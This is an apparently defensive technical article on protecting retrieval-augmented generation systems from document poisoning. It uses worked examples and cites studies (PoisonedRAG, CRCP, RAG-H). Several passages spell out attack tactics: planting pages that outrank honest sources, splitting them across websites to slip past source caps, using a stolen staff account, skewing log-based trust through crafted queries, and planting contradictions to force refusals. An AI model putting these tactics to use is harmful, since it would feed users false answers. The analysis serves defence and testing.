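Each defence leaves a gap that another can partly cover. The defences also change each other's inputs, so the order in which they run can determine the system's answer, and settings that work for one defence on its own can cause harm when the defences are combined.

### The order of the steps

1. When someone adds a document, the system verifies its author, stores its source and trust label, and checks whether it would become a hub or belongs to a group of similar new documents.
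2. When a question arrives, the retriever fetches a wide pool of candidates, such as 50 for a final list of five. If the system has a reranker, it rescores them.
3. A grouping filter, if the operator uses one, removes suspicious clusters from the pool.
4. The system applies trust weights and sorts the candidates again.
5. It goes down the new order, applies the source cap and stops at five passages.
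6. The generator answers, preferably from each passage separately.
7. The system logs the question, the candidates and the final list.

The grouping filter has to run before the cap. GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three passages, so if a cap of two ran first, five poisoned passages from one website would shrink to a pair that the filter cannot remove.

Trust weighting should also come before the cap. Suppose a company wiki counts as one source and may take two places. Two unreviewed pages have similarities of 0.90 and 0.89, and a reviewed page has 0.86. If the cap runs first, it drops the reviewed page, and later weighting can't restore it. If the system first adds 0.05 for review, the reviewed page scores 0.91 and gets a place.

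The log should record the candidates before the cap is applied, because the cap hides flooding. If one website supplies the five closest matches and the cap removes three, the final list contains only two of them. Hub scans should likewise use raw similarity, because trust weights raise the retrieval counts of internal documents.

### One question through the pipeline

An employee asks how long the company must keep invoices. The correct answer in this example is seven years, but an attacker has published five pages on a new website that give the answer as two years. The operator gives internal passages a bonus of 0.05 and sends five passages to the generator, with at most two from any one source.

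| Source | Answer | Similarity | Score with trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New website (external), five passages | two years | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 | unchanged |
| Tax authority (external) | seven years | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Finance manual (internal), first passage | seven years | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Accountancy firm (external) | seven years | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Legal department (internal) | seven years | 0.78 | 0.83 |
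| Finance manual (internal), second passage | none | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the generator answers from each passage separately and the system counts votes, the settings give these results:

| Settings | Votes for seven years | Votes for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 | 5 |
| Trust bonus only | 0 | 5 |
| Cap only | 3 | 2 |
| Trust bonus and cap | 3 | 2 |
| Trust bonus and cap, but only five candidates from each group | 2 | 2 |

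Most of the effect comes from the cap. The bonus only replaces the accountancy firm with the legal department, because the attacker's lead over the finance manual is larger than 0.05.

The last row shows why the pool must be wide. Five internal and five external candidates are enough for a trust weight alone, but here the attacker's pages fill all five external places, so no passage from the tax authority enters the pool. The cap then removes three of the attacker's pages, and the system has no honest external passage to replace them with. The attacker could fill a larger pool by planting more pages. The operator can prevent this by applying the cap during the search, so that the database returns at most two passages from each source.

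If the attacker spreads the five pages over two websites, the cap lets four through and the false answer wins by four votes to one. If the cap is lowered to one passage per source, the correct answer wins again, by three votes to two.

### Where the defences conflict

If an operator labels the whole internal collection as one source, a cap of two passages per source limits internal passages to two of the five places, even on a question about the company's own leave policy. The other three go to external passages, however poorly they match. An attacker with two websites could take all three by outranking only the other external candidates. Counting each department or author as a separate source avoids this. Exempting internal documents from the cap would too, but it would remove the limit on how many passages a compromised employee could place.

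Strong trust weights make such an employee more dangerous. Suppose the attacker adds the five invoice passages through a stolen staff account instead of a website, and the cap allows two per account. With the bonus of 0.05, the list contains two poisoned passages and one each from the finance manual, the tax authority and the legal department, so the correct answer wins by three votes to two. With weights of 0.95 for internal and 0.40 for external passages, the tax authority's score falls to 0.34. The second passage from the finance manual scores 0.67 and takes its place, although it doesn't answer the question. The vote is then tied at two each, even though the cap worked as intended.

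Feeding log signals into trust scores creates another weakness, because anyone who can ask questions can then influence the ranking. Suppose a source supplies 100 of the 10,000 passages retrieved in a week, and the system halves a source's trust weight whenever its share doubles. An attacker asks 100 questions that each retrieve five passages, two of them from that source. Its share rises from 1% to 2.9% (300 of 10,500), and the system demotes a legitimate, unaltered source. A rule that rewards frequently retrieved sources would instead let the attacker promote a planted source by asking questions that retrieve it.

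It is safer for a person to review a log signal and decide whether to change the source's trust weight. The operator can also base automatic signals on the scheduled test questions, because outsiders' queries don't affect those results.

### Checking embeddings when documents arrive

Amine Raji, an independent security adviser according to a conference profile on Sched, built a small demonstration of layered defences. In *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, published under the name aminerj, he reports that an attack on a five-document collection succeeded 95% of the time with no defence and 20% of the time when the only defence was a check on embeddings as documents were added.

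The attack used three fabricated documents that presented a company's true figure of $24.7 million as an error and "corrected" it to $8.3 million. The attack worked even when the generator also received the legitimate document. aminerj describes the sign of attack as a group of documents that arrive together, lie close together in embedding space and refer to one another.

The other layers were much less effective. Strengthening the generator's instructions lowered the success rate only to 85%, and a summary on daily.dev reports that cleaning the text of incoming documents had no effect. With all five layers, including access controls and output monitoring, the attack still succeeded 10% of the time.

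These figures come from a demonstration and cannot predict performance elsewhere. Three of the eight documents in the collection were fabricated, which aminerj calls the best case for the attacker. The set-up may also have been easy for the detector, because a large collection contains many legitimate groups of similar documents. One commenter's example is an archive of one person's interviews, where many passages make the same point. An attacker who adds only one document, as in CorruptRAG, leaves no group for the detector to find.

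The same commenter objects that comparing each new passage with every stored one would become too slow. A vector index speeds this up, since finding a new passage's nearest neighbours is the same kind of search the system runs to retrieve passages for a question. Checking whether flagged documents overlap for honest reasons is harder because someone has to read them.

### What chunking and reranking already do

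Many attack studies use a simpler pipeline than a typical product does. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two ordinary steps, neither of which is a security measure. It split documents into short passages (chunking) and used a reranker to choose among the retrieved passages.

The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator. The Joint-GCG attack tunes its text against the retriever and the generator together. Nie and colleagues designed the CRCP attack for the longer pipeline.

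| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The two steps reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The share of correct answers was 46.2% in the short pipeline and 45.1% in the long one.

Cutting poisoned documents into pieces provides some of the protection. With passages of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, the best piece of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. At 512 characters it kept about 71%, close to the 70% that Nie and colleagues found a piece needed to get through reranking reliably. Operators who use longer passages may therefore get less protection than the table suggests.

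CRCP shows that the protection depends on the attacker ignoring these steps. In the main test, the attacker had open models similar to those in the target system. Adding TrustRAG lowered CRCP's success rate only to 68–79%, depending on the question set and generator.

An operator should test the three defences with the system's reranker in place and include at least one attack that survives it. If the reranker already stops most PoisonedRAG passages, testing a trust weight without it will overstate how much protection the weight adds to the full system.

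A reranker can also help detect poisoning. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reranker's internal activations to detect whether any retrieved passages are poisoned and to locate them. This would let an operator add a filter without adding another model to compare the question with each passage.

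### Honest evidence lost to rejection rules

Wrongly rejecting a passage does more damage than wrongly lowering its rank. Sung and colleagues measured this with a simple admission rule, which decides whether a candidate may enter the final list. The rule targets poisoned documents that repeat the question. It calculates the share of the question's words that a document contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects the document if that share reaches a threshold.

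At a threshold of 0.95, the rule removed every poisoned document that contained the full question. They also tested documents that contained only four of the question's words:

| Threshold | nDCG without an attack (SciFact / NFCorpus) | Questions that retrieved a four-word poisoned document (SciFact / NFCorpus) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.465 / 0.267 | – |
| 0.95 | 0.440 / 0.134 | 78.0% / 22.3% |
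| 0.40 | 0.082 / 0.065 | 5.3% / 0.3% |

The strict threshold stopped nearly all these documents but made the retriever almost useless. Even the lenient threshold halved nDCG on NFCorpus. Question length probably explains much of the difference between the collections. With common words removed, questions averaged 8.3 words on SciFact and 2.5 on NFCorpus. A relevant document can easily contain both words of a two-word question, and the rule then rejects it.

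This loss grows when several layers reject passages. If three filters each remove 10% of legitimate passages and their errors are independent, only 73% remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Retrieving a larger pool can replace some of the lost passages, but on NFCorpus about 4% of questions had fewer than ten candidates left even from a pool of 50.

The same study allows a rough estimate of how much a source cap would help. With five poisoned documents per question, nDCG was 0.183 on SciFact and 0.160 on NFCorpus; with one, it was 0.328 and 0.230. If all five documents came from one source, a cap of one document per source would produce nearly the same lists as a single planted document. It would recover about half of the lost nDCG on SciFact and two-thirds on NFCorpus, while MMR recovered about a fifth on SciFact and almost nothing on NFCorpus. This estimate assumes that the cap excludes no useful legitimate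 documents. The remaining poisoned document would still reach the generator.

### RAG-H, a complete layered system

Ceraku (2026), in *RAG-H*, combines most of these steps in a system for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The system works as follows:

1. At ingestion, it checks signatures, required fields and the source's reputation, and combines them into a trust score. It rejects documents with low scores and labels those with medium scores as low confidence.
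2. For each question, it makes a shortlist by similarity and reranks it by credibility, which depends on how well other documents support each one. Analysts' verdicts on past evidence raise or lower a source's reputation.
3. Before generation, it deletes lines that look like instructions to the model.
4. If overall trust is too low or the evidence is contradictory, it sends the case to an analyst and blocks automatic action.

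The shortlist keeps credible documents on unrelated subjects out of the results. But the second ranking uses credibility alone, so a credible document at the bottom of the shortlist can displace the closest match. The length of the shortlist therefore limits how much less relevant a credible document can be and still rank first, as the margin does in a trust-weighting rule.

Ceraku tested the system on 300 threat-intelligence documents, 90 of them poisoned, with 100 automatically generated questions and GPT-4o-mini. The median poisoned share of the top five fell from about 60% to 40%, or from three passages to two. A typical list therefore no longer had a poisoned majority, which matters for any voting method that follows. However, a random selection of five documents would be 30% poisoned on average, so poisoned documents still appeared more often than they would by chance.

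Ceraku reports that the ingestion and retrieval controls together reduced the impact of poisoning most, and that verification at generation added a smaller benefit. It gives no figures for the system with individual layers switched off, so the published results do not show how much each layer contributed.

The layers may also fail together, because the trust score from ingestion guides the later stages. Suppose one check misses 20% of poisoned documents and another misses 50%. If their errors are independent, 10% get past both. If both rely on the source's reputation, the 20% that get past the first may all get past the second. Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

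RAG-H gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system on both the clean and the poisoned collection. Ceraku attributes this to refusals, which count as wrong answers in the test. A refusal does less harm than a false report that leads a team to block the wrong address. But an attacker who cannot make the system give a false answer could plant contradictions to make it refuse, and so fill the analysts' queue.

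The time each step takes depends mainly on whether it calls a language model. RAG-H's retrieval controls added only milliseconds, and MMR added about 1.5 milliseconds in Sung and colleagues' test. Source caps and trust weights need only stored labels and a new sort, so they should also add little time. Defences that call the generator once per passage, such as RobustRAG, add much more. RAG-H responded faster overall than the undefended system, but mainly because short refusals take less time to generate than full answers.
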